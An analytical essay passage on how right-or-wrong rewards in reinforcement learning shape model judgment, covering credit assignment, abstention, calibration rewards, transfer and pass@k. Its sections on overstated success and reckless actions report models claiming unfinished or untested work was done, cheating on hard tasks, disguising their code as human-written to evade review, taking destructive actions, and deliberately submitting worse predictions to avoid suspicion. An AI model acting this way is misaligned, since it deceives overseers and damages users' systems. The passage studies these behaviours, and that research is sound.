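Long episodes add a further difficulty, because one score at the end has to cover everything the model did. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. According to Zhang's (2026) survey of the subject, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a school-level word problem takes one turn and a few hundred tokens, while fixing a bug in a real software project takes 20 to 100 turns or more and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If the agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and the job fails, dozens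 of good later actions get the same penalty.

In a toy example, a good first decision raises the final score by one point compared with a bad one, and each later decision adds or subtracts one point at random. With 9 later decisions, a developer needs about 72 episodes with the good first decision and 72 with the bad one to measure the effect to within half a point (one standard error). With 99 later decisions, the developer needs about 792 of each, because the first decision's effect is still one point but the later decisions add eleven times as much variance to the score.

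Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), who trained simulated robots to walk, explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the update gets noisier over longer periods because the effect of one action mixes with the effects of the actions before and after it. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified case with independent steps, where the only effect of a longer horizon is to add noise. Real episodes are more complicated, and Zhang cautions that no universal rule ties the noise to length alone, since it also depends on how the actions relate to one another and on the method's baseline.

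The classic remedy is a value function, a second model that estimates at each point how well the episode will probably end. If the estimate drops sharply after turn 3, training can penalize turn 3 without waiting for the episode to end. The estimate may be wrong, though, and Schulman and colleagues consider that kind of error worse than noise because more data won't necessarily remove it.

They also used a discount factor, which gives later effects less weight. With a factor of 0.99 per step, an effect 100 steps later counts for 37% of its real size, and one 500 steps later for less than 1%. This reduces the noise by ignoring late consequences, so it is poorly suited to training foresight. The usual form of GRPO has no discount, so it keeps both the late effects and the noise.

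Newer methods try to find the steps that mattered. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarizes its work as it goes and cites turns as critical. The method then compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, and uses the comparison to strengthen the credit those turns receive. It beat the strongest competing methods on hard search and research tasks. *TRACE* (2026) also adds feedback on individual turns, so that an agent can learn from useful progress in an attempt that fails.

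These methods make better use of an outcome once it exists, and they work best where a developer can check or repeat the steps. Zhang describes the cleanest test of whether an action helped, which is to restore the exact situation before it, try something else, and compare the results. This is rarely possible with real decisions. Without it, hidden circumstances may have influenced both the choice and the result, so a record of what the agent saw, did and achieved may not even show whether the action helped or hurt.

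### Few bits, well aimed

Reinforcement learning often takes a model from poor to excellent at a task within a few thousand steps, even though the arithmetic suggests that the feedback contains few bits of information. This may be because nearly all of those bits concern the task.

*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, supports both halves of that explanation. LoRA trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training even the smallest standard adapter worked as well as training the whole model. That adapter had 3 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while the model had 8 billion.

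The company had expected this from counting bits. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits. A set of 3 million parameters has ample room for that. R1-Zero's entire run could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. The accompanying proof sketch notes that the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ in the update formula depends only on the model and what it wrote. Everything the update contains about the task must therefore come through the advantage, a single number with few possible values.

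*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, on top of a model with about 7.6 billion. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%. On six harder or broader mathematics tests taken together, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from full training.

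Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a worked solution has to store both the reasoning that matters and many incidental details of wording, because nothing in the solution marks which is which. Rewards distinguish the two, because only features that help the model succeed correlate with high scores. The effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many attempts.

The result has limits. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed more parameters to do as well. Training also took many attempts, even though it changed the weights very little. Setting 26 bytes took 90,000 scored attempts, from three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each problem per pass.

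Still, I think the reply succeeds against the idea that low information makes reinforcement learning weak. It gives much less reason to expect reinforcement learning to improve judgment. If the bits are effective because they concern only the rewarded task, they contain almost nothing about other tasks, so we should expect uneven ability. Pretraining covers everything people write about and improves many abilities a little, while reinforcement learning improves a few a lot. On this account, Ord is right about breadth, even if "extreme inefficiency" is a misleading name for the cause.

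The reply also holds only if the model can almost do the task already. A few bits of feedback can bring out an ability the model almost has, but they can't teach it a language from nothing. Judgment might well be such an ability, since models are trained on a great deal of text about good and bad decisions. In that case a small number of well-targeted scores could improve it considerably, though somebody would still have to produce them.

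Partial credit is an easier way to get more information from each attempt. The calendar function described at the beginning had a dozen tests, so a score that counts the tests passed has 13 possible values and could carry up to 3.7 bits instead of 1. More importantly, the score can distinguish between failed attempts. If all eight attempts fail, one that passed nine tests still scores higher than one that passed two. Ord accepts that graded scores could help but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each. Graded scores also require something to grade along the way. If a decision's effects take six months to appear, a finer scale makes the eventual result more informative, but the model still has to wait six months for it.

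### Learning about consequences from text

The limit applies to learning from the outcomes of the model's own actions, but a model can still learn about consequences in general by reading about them.

In pretraining, a model can learn from written accounts of failures, such as an engineer's report on a database migration that broke a mailing job. The report explains which job failed, why nobody noticed for a week and which check would have caught it. Any delay before the consequences appeared is over by the time the model sees the report, and the model gets a few bits of information from every token. The internet contains a huge number of such reports, along with court rulings, medical case studies and histories of failed companies. People write far more about bridges that collapse than about those that stay up, so rare disasters are, if anything, overrepresented.

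An agent's own episodes also contain much more than one bit of information. When a command fails, it returns an error message that may explain exactly what the command did. But the policy-gradient update adjusts the probabilities of the model's own tokens and doesn't train the model to predict that message. Thinking Machines points out that other kinds of reinforcement learning do train a system to predict what it will observe, so the system might learn much more from each episode. The one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods.

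So a model could know a great deal about what migrations tend to break without ever having received a late score. But it may still not check for the mailing job before running the script. If no test in its training covered such a job, checking for one made no difference to its score.

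## What a right-or-wrong reward fails to teach

Scoring success as 1 and everything else as 0 trains against some parts of judgment rather than just leaving them untrained. It discourages a model from admitting ignorance and can reward a dangerous shortcut.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If it guesses, its expected score is 0.1. If it writes "I don't know", it scores 0, the same as for a wrong answer. So guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

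DeepSeek's method updates the model's weights by comparing the rewards for a group of attempts at the same question. Suppose the model guesses in seven of eight attempts, answers "I don't know" in the eighth, and one guess happens to be right. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each, so training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong guess. Answering "I don't know" never gets a positive advantage, however the guesses turn out.

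A right-or-wrong reward also gives a model no credit for being honest about its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard reward is the same for a lucky guess as for an answer the model had good reason to be sure of.

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, and a developer can do the same. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $c$, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. That threshold is 50% for a one-point deduction and 90% for a nine-point deduction. But somebody has to choose $c$, and the right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

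### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should have abstained from answering. One question gives a dog's prednisone prescription as 5 mg per kilogram and asks for the dose, but leaves out the dog's weight. Asking for the weight would count as abstaining. The team made unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary word problems. A grading model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, decided whether each response abstained.

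Two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models often made up information that was missing from the question. Letting them reason longer improved their accuracy, but their ability to recognize when not to answer stayed the same or got worse.

This comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models had learned mainly by imitating other models' written reasoning. The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* models allow a cleaner test because the institute published a copy after each training stage. The models abstained less often after the RLVR stage. On questions with missing context, though, abstention had already dropped sharply during the earlier fine-tuning on worked examples, perhaps because few of those examples had missing context.

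Tu and colleagues report similar figures for a set of factual questions. Their table includes calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is always 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

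| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary chat version | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning version | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary chat version | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning version | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

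The shared questions are those that all the models in a family attempted. The two families had different question sets, so results can only be compared within a family. Imitating a reasoning model was enough to remove nearly all of Qwen's abstentions, but it didn't improve Qwen's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 also stopped abstaining, but it became more accurate and better calibrated. Tu and colleagues call such side effects the "RLVR tax" but say they are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

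Small open models still have this problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions and found that reasoning training made them worse at abstaining. The models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, and adding a reward for efficient reasoning helped them abstain.

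Frontier models do better. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report that a developer publishes with a new model) uses a net score of correct answers minus incorrect ones, which is the one-point deduction described above. Mythos Preview had the highest net scores of any Claude model tested. It also had the lowest rate of inventing missing context, for example when a prompt mentioned an attachment that wasn't there. Anthropic chose the missing-context prompts partly because an earlier model, Opus 4.6, did badly on them, which exaggerates the improvement over that model. Still, heavy training on checkable tasks evidently doesn't stop a developer from teaching a model when to hold back.

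### Paying for honest confidence

Plain RLVR tends to make models more confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with DeepSeek's method and tested it on AIME problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on correct responses, so it doesn't discourage complete certainty. The model can remain certain even when it gets an unfamiliar problem wrong.

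Damani and colleagues found something similar on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. Ordinary RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. But the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so the error fell mostly because accuracy had moved closer to the model's usual confidence. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

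Their repair, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual score:

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-(q-\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}])^2$$

A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. To find the best $q$, suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being correct. The expected reward is then

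$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term on the right is zero when $q=p$ and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.27. A model that states its true chance earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

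The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. The choice of penalty also matters because the logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest probabilities, can subtract more than a correct answer adds. A model that states 50% confidence and is right half the time would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 it could get from a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

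On HotpotQA, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary RLVR, and was almost as accurate (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On mathematics, the error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its HotpotQA error only to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward. The improvement carried over only partly to the six other datasets, where RLCR's error was still 0.21. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

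Ma and colleagues found that training for accuracy and training for calibration can interfere with each other. In their tests, RLCR was somewhat less accurate than ordinary RLVR. They prove that when a model is overconfident, the change to the weights that most improves accuracy points partly against the change that most improves calibration. The algebra above still holds, because it describes the best possible output, not how smoothly training will reach it. Ma and colleagues' method avoids the conflict by applying one reward to the answer's tokens and another to the tokens of the confidence statement. It matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR and reduced calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Models trained to write down a confidence tend to use only a handful of different numbers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) addresses this separate weakness by reading the confidence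 directly from the model's token probabilities, which also improves abstention.

Some decisions also need more than a single answer with a confidence. A doctor who sees a patient with fever and pain on the lower right side may suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone and order tests for both. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) therefore extended the reward to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. On a medical dataset, a model trained with the multiple-answer version of the right-or-wrong reward listed more of the correct diagnoses than one trained to give a single answer (0.79 against 0.62 on the study's measure). But its first choice was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model.

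RLCR trains a model to estimate only the probability that its answer matches the answer key. For the database migration, that would be the chance that the script passes its tests. A model could state 95%, be perfectly calibrated about the tests, and still break the mailing job every time. The reward also doesn't depend on how much harm an error would cause, although 95% confidence is plenty for a crossword clue and too little for a dangerous drug dose. Whoever uses the model must still decide how much confidence is enough. RLCR also requires a known outcome, so extending it to consequences would mean collecting data on real events to score predictions against.

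### Damage the verifier does not measure

Say an agent succeeds at 80% of its migrations. It then discovers a shortcut, working directly on the live database, which raises its success rate to 85%. The shortcut also has a 2% chance of causing damage that costs as much as 100 successful jobs are worth. If the verifier checks only whether the migration worked, the average reward rises by 0.05. The true change in value is

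$$0.05-0.02\times100=-1.95$$

In a thousand jobs, the shortcut produces 50 extra successes and 20 disasters, and the disasters cancel out 2,000 successes. The shortcut would be worth taking only if each disaster canceled out fewer than 2.5 successes.

The reward misses the damage here because nobody wrote a check for it, not because the damage is rare. If all eight attempts in a group used the shortcut, about 15% of groups would contain at least one damaging attempt, so a verifier that checked for damage would find many cases.

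Even detecting the damage might not be enough to discourage the shortcut. Suppose the verifier subtracts 100 points for damage. DeepSeek's method divides by the group's standard deviation, and one terrible score among eight makes that deviation very large. The damaging attempt gets an advantage of about −2.65 whether the damage is worth 100 successes or 10,000. Averaged over all attempts, this lowers the shortcut's advantage by about 0.05, while its extra successes raise it by about 0.1, so training would still favor the shortcut. Leaving out the division would fix this case, because the penalty would keep its full size.

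A right-or-wrong reward is also given regardless of the reasoning that led to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (ICML 2026) measured how much a model's written reasoning affects its final answer and whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models on reasoning puzzles, RLVR raised accuracy but did not reliably improve either measure.

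If a model's stated reasons have little to do with its answer, that may not matter much for a puzzle with a known answer. It does matter for a decision whose outcome is years away, because the stated reasons are most of what a supervisor can examine. In the paper, a small amount of fine-tuning on worked examples before RLVR helped. Adding the two measures to the reward also helped and did not reduce accuracy.

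### Overstated success

An agent's final report can also earn credit it doesn't deserve. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research described this problem in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large or hard-to-check tasks, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what they had left out.

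Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to a different way of handling concurrent tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. In another case, a setup script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the task was done.

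Models cheated outright most often on very hard tasks without a clean automatic score, and on some of these Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. When building software exploits, for example, models sometimes simulated parts of the attack and presented the result as a full success.

Greenblatt attributes the behavior mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. The models tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong, and Greenblatt guesses that training had rewarded them for leaving out steps that might visibly fail and for not mentioning it. On this account, the trouble starts where the verifier stops. If a grader sees only a report, a model can raise its score by improving the work or by improving the report, and the second is often easier. (Graders that work from a written list of criteria have their own version of this problem.)

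This is one person's experience, and it is unusual because Greenblatt pushes models to their limits on long autonomous projects. He had no access to Anthropic's training data, so he inferred his explanation from the models' behavior. He also concedes that it is often unclear whether a failure comes from bad incentives or a lack of ability. He forecast that the specific problems would probably (about 70%) shrink greatly within a year, but that similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work is.

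Some of Anthropic's observations are similar to his. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, lists shortcomings seen in internal use. The model reported a production release as healthy without checking enough, and claimed to have tested work end to end when it had not. It also tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

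### Reckless actions for the user's sake

The same system card reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page in a wiki about the Mythos Preview card, says that Anthropic uses "reckless" to include ignoring safety limits stated by the user or implied by common sense. As the shortcut example would lead us to expect, the model pursues the goal it was given and discounts damage to everything else.

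These incidents have become rare. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 reports the incidents it describes in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean up to 100 incidents a day at a million completions a day. According to the card, the incidents were aimed at finishing the user's task, with no independent goal behind them. The rate of destructive actions had earlier fallen more steeply, from 25% to 0.8% over the two generations leading to Mythos Preview, according to *Overview*, another page of the same wiki.

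OpenAI reports a similar improvement in realistic browsing and office settings, where GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or losing data. The developer blog Tenten puts the rate of unintended behavior on OpenAI's internal computer-use test at 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra.

Such large drops make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning on tasks must produce reckless agents. We would expect them if developers had started to measure the damage and train against it, but the companies changed many things between models, so outsiders can't tell what caused the drops. The tests also cover only the kinds of damage their designers thought to include.

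### Missing foresight or unused foresight

A reckless agent may have failed to predict the damage, or it may have predicted the damage and gone ahead. In the first case it has to learn how the world works, while in the second it mainly needs a different reward.

Several findings suggest that models often have knowledge they don't use. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed doubt in their chains of thought but still gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models recognize unsolvable problems, even when they answer them. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained small classifiers on a forecasting model's internal activity, and the classifiers' probabilities were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Anthropic's analysis of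 Mythos 5's internals indicated that the model was aware it was overstepping while it did so.

In one test, Mythos Preview used administrator access to find the correct answers to a prediction task. It could have submitted predictions with almost no error, but it noted in its reasoning that a human reviewer might find this suspicious, and it submitted less accurate ones to protect its score. In four other transcripts from the same review, the model found a way to cheat but declined to use it on ethical grounds, sometimes accepting a score of zero.

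However, an agent can know it is breaking a rule without foreseeing the consequences. It can recognize that it shouldn't delete a file without knowing who needs it. When Greenblatt's models admitted to skipping work, they were answering a pointed question about something they had already done, which is much easier than predicting a problem nobody has mentioned. In another of Anthropic's examples, Mythos 5 risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution. That looks more like a failure to investigate than a decision to ignore a known risk.

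A developer could separate the two explanations by giving a second copy of the model the same information before the migration and asking what might break. If the copy names the mailing job and the agent goes ahead without checking, the agent could have foreseen the problem, but its training gave it no reason to try. If the copy also misses the job, a better reward for caution would not be enough. Most of the evidence concerns facts the model could already access, such as a missing weight, a failed script or a forbidden command. There is much less evidence about whether a model can predict what will fail later in a system it has never seen.

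## How far gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones

The claim that RLVR favors skill over judgment assumes that gains on checkable tasks transfer only partly to judgment. Researchers can check part of this assumption by training a model on checkable tasks and testing it on other kinds.

### Training on mathematics and training on chat

Most comparisons vary the type of reward and the source of the prompts together, because training with a verifier usually uses mathematics prompts, while training with a reward model usually uses conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Its main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters that had been through pretraining but not the usual training as an assistant. Each run used the same reinforcement learning method and 5,000 prompts, and the runs differed only in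 the source of the prompts and the type of reward.

The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many subjects, or chat requests, such as one for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model, which had no access to the known answers.

In the table below, MATH500 contains 500 competition problems and HumanEval contains 164 programming tasks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests. For the last two, another language model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

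| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

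Checkable training did improve open-ended answers. The model that practiced only on checked mathematics made 45% of the chat-trained model's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard. But its AlpacaEval 2 score leveled off, at 27.2, 29.7 and 29.9 after 5, 10 and 15 passes through the mathematics problems, while the chat-trained model's score rose from 42.4 to 45.1 to 61.2. More checkable data made little difference. General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3.

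Switching to a reward model while keeping the mathematics problems added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Solutions to a competition problem differ mainly in whether they are correct, so a reward model has few other qualities to reinforce. The large gains required both a reward model and prompts with many possible good answers.

Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics, was surprisingly strong. Chat training improved MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may contain some knowledge of what correct reasoning looks like. When they trained the chat model further on checked mathematics, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, but further training on checked questions from many subjects left it at 60.4.

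The chat-trained model had an advantage on the open-ended tests because its reward model predicted people's preferences, and the judges in those tests do much the same. Part of its lead may therefore come from training that resembled the tests. But one judge's preferences and longer answers don't explain the whole lead. The chat model also stayed ahead under a second judge, which gave lower scores, and on a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting.

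The models were also small, and each test called for a single reply without extended reasoning. Most importantly, a preference score does not measure foresight. A judge comparing two replies about a database migration cannot find out which one would have broken the mailing job.

### How much of the gain is learning to be an assistant

Some of the improvement probably came from learning when to stop writing. About a quarter of the original Qwen model's Arena-Hard responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after training on math problems with checkable answers. Stopping in time makes a response much better, but it has little to do with judgment.

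Yin and colleagues also repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Training on checked mathematics raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. So most of the transfer seen in Qwen may have been a one-time gain that ordinary assistant training would also have produced. But the Llama model gained only about 3 points on MATH500, so it had less improvement to carry over.

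*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared models trained with RLVR on mathematics with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The mathematics-trained models did worse on WildBench, a chat test built from varied user requests. The paper concludes that skills from RLVR do not generalize to everyday reasoning tasks such as writing emails, outlining essays and making to-do lists.

The apparent size of the transfer can depend heavily on the model's measured score before training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and saw its score on ACPBench, a planning test, rise from 10.7% to 65.4%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same model on mathematics problems that Huan's team had released. Their trained model scored 66.1%, but they measured the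 untrained model at 54.3%. Their gain was therefore 12 points rather than 55, presumably because the teams prompted or scored the untrained model differently.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index:

$$\text{Transferability Index}=\frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics tests}}\times 100$$

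The index was 29.3 for four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. One conversation test raised it sharply because its score started at only 10.0%, so a rise to 28.2% counted as a relative gain of 182%. Without that test, the index would be about 4.6, so it would be misleading to conclude that nearly a third of the improvement carried over.

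Huan and colleagues' comparison of training methods is more solid. Training a model to imitate worked solutions lowered its instruction-following score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while training the same model with reinforcement learning left the score at 70.0%. An audit of more than 20 other models showed a similar pattern. RLVR seems to damage other abilities less than imitation does, even when it doesn't improve them.

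### Planning, common sense and social reasoning

Cheng and colleagues gave two models the same mathematics training, so their results are less likely to reflect a quirk of one model. One of the models, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, had already been trained as an assistant.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
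| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Refusing the right requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

On each of planning, common sense and tool use, one model improved and the other got worse. Gemma got worse at common sense about time, such as knowing that a vacation takes longer than a walk. Both models also got worse at following instructions and at refusing the right requests, although Gemma's declines were small. Of these tests, refusal comes closest to measuring judgment about when to hold back.

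Results on social reasoning look somewhat better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) used psychological experiments to examine how RLVR-trained models work out what other people believe. It attributes their advantage to greater robustness rather than new ways of reasoning. *MARO* (2026) tested the reverse direction and found that training on simulated social interaction improved mathematics and instruction following, and that more complex social settings helped more. Like the chat result, this suggests that some useful habits apply to both kinds of task, though *MARO*'s account of these habits is largely conjecture.

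Training on moral questions can make a model's judgments more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model wrote competing arguments about moral dilemmas and was rewarded based on its own verdicts on them. On separate tests, changes in how a question was presented flipped its answer about half as often as before. But its accuracy fell, and it became more likely to accept the framing of a question. Because the training had no answer key, this experiment doesn't measure transfer from checkable tasks.

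None of these studies measures transfer to consequence evaluation. ACPBench comes closest, since its questions are about what actions will do, but they describe small worlds with stated rules, so the right answer follows from the description, which would not include the mailing job. A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could train models as Yin and colleagues did, ask each model before and after training what a series of proposed software changes would break, and then make the changes in a sandbox to check the answers.

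### More ability, or more reliable ability

Whether RLVR could bring out judgment depends partly on whether it creates abilities at all. A pretrained model might already be able to make good decisions but do so only occasionally. Researchers look for hidden ability of this kind with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then for that problem

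$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems and the untrained model solves each one 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 47.5%. If the model gets a hundred attempts at each problem and needs only one success, the untrained model averages 99.4% and the trained one 50%. Training has made the model far more useful, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

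In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RLVR solved more mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems than the original models when given few attempts, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter original model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not add new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

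In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted the correct solutions that models gained and lost through training, allowing thousands of attempts per problem. One small model kept 2,388 solutions, lost 175 and gained 48, despite unusually long training designed to encourage exploration. Losses outnumbered gains in every model tested, although the difference was tiny for some larger models (23 lost and 16 gained in one case).

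One objection is that pass@k gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. With a thousand attempts at a problem whose answer is a whole number, a model may guess correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better evidence because it came out after the original model's training data ended.

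A smaller language model graded the solutions in that study, reading each one several times, and it could make mistakes. The advantage was also less clear on two easier tests and absent on a third that contained a lot of physics. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand and reached a different conclusion. The original model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest school problems it answered correctly. Lucky guessing may explain much of the original model's late catch-up on AIME, but it can't explain all of it.

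Cheng and colleagues' newer results suggest that neither side's finding holds in general. Mathematics training raised Qwen's success on BoxNet, a puzzle it had rarely solved, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On the 2024 AIME exam, one-attempt accuracy doubled, but the score with 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of only two problems on the 30-problem exam. Whether scores rose or fell depended on the model, the test and the training data, and large gains came mostly where the original model had rarely succeeded.

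### What the dispute means for judgment

If Yue and colleagues are right, RLVR can't give a model judgment that pretraining did not supply, but it could make existing judgment reliable. Reliability would matter because a real decision is made only once, so the first attempt has to be good. In mathematics, an unreliable model is still useful because a user with a verifier can take a thousand attempts and keep one that passes. However, making judgment reliable through RLVR requires a verifier too, at least during training. Distillation would avoid the need for a verifier, but it requires a teacher with better judgment.

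Wen and colleagues offer a more hopeful account, in which rewarding right answers also strengthens sound reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With large groups of attempts, the average advantage of a soundly reasoned attempt under DeepSeek's method is

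$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

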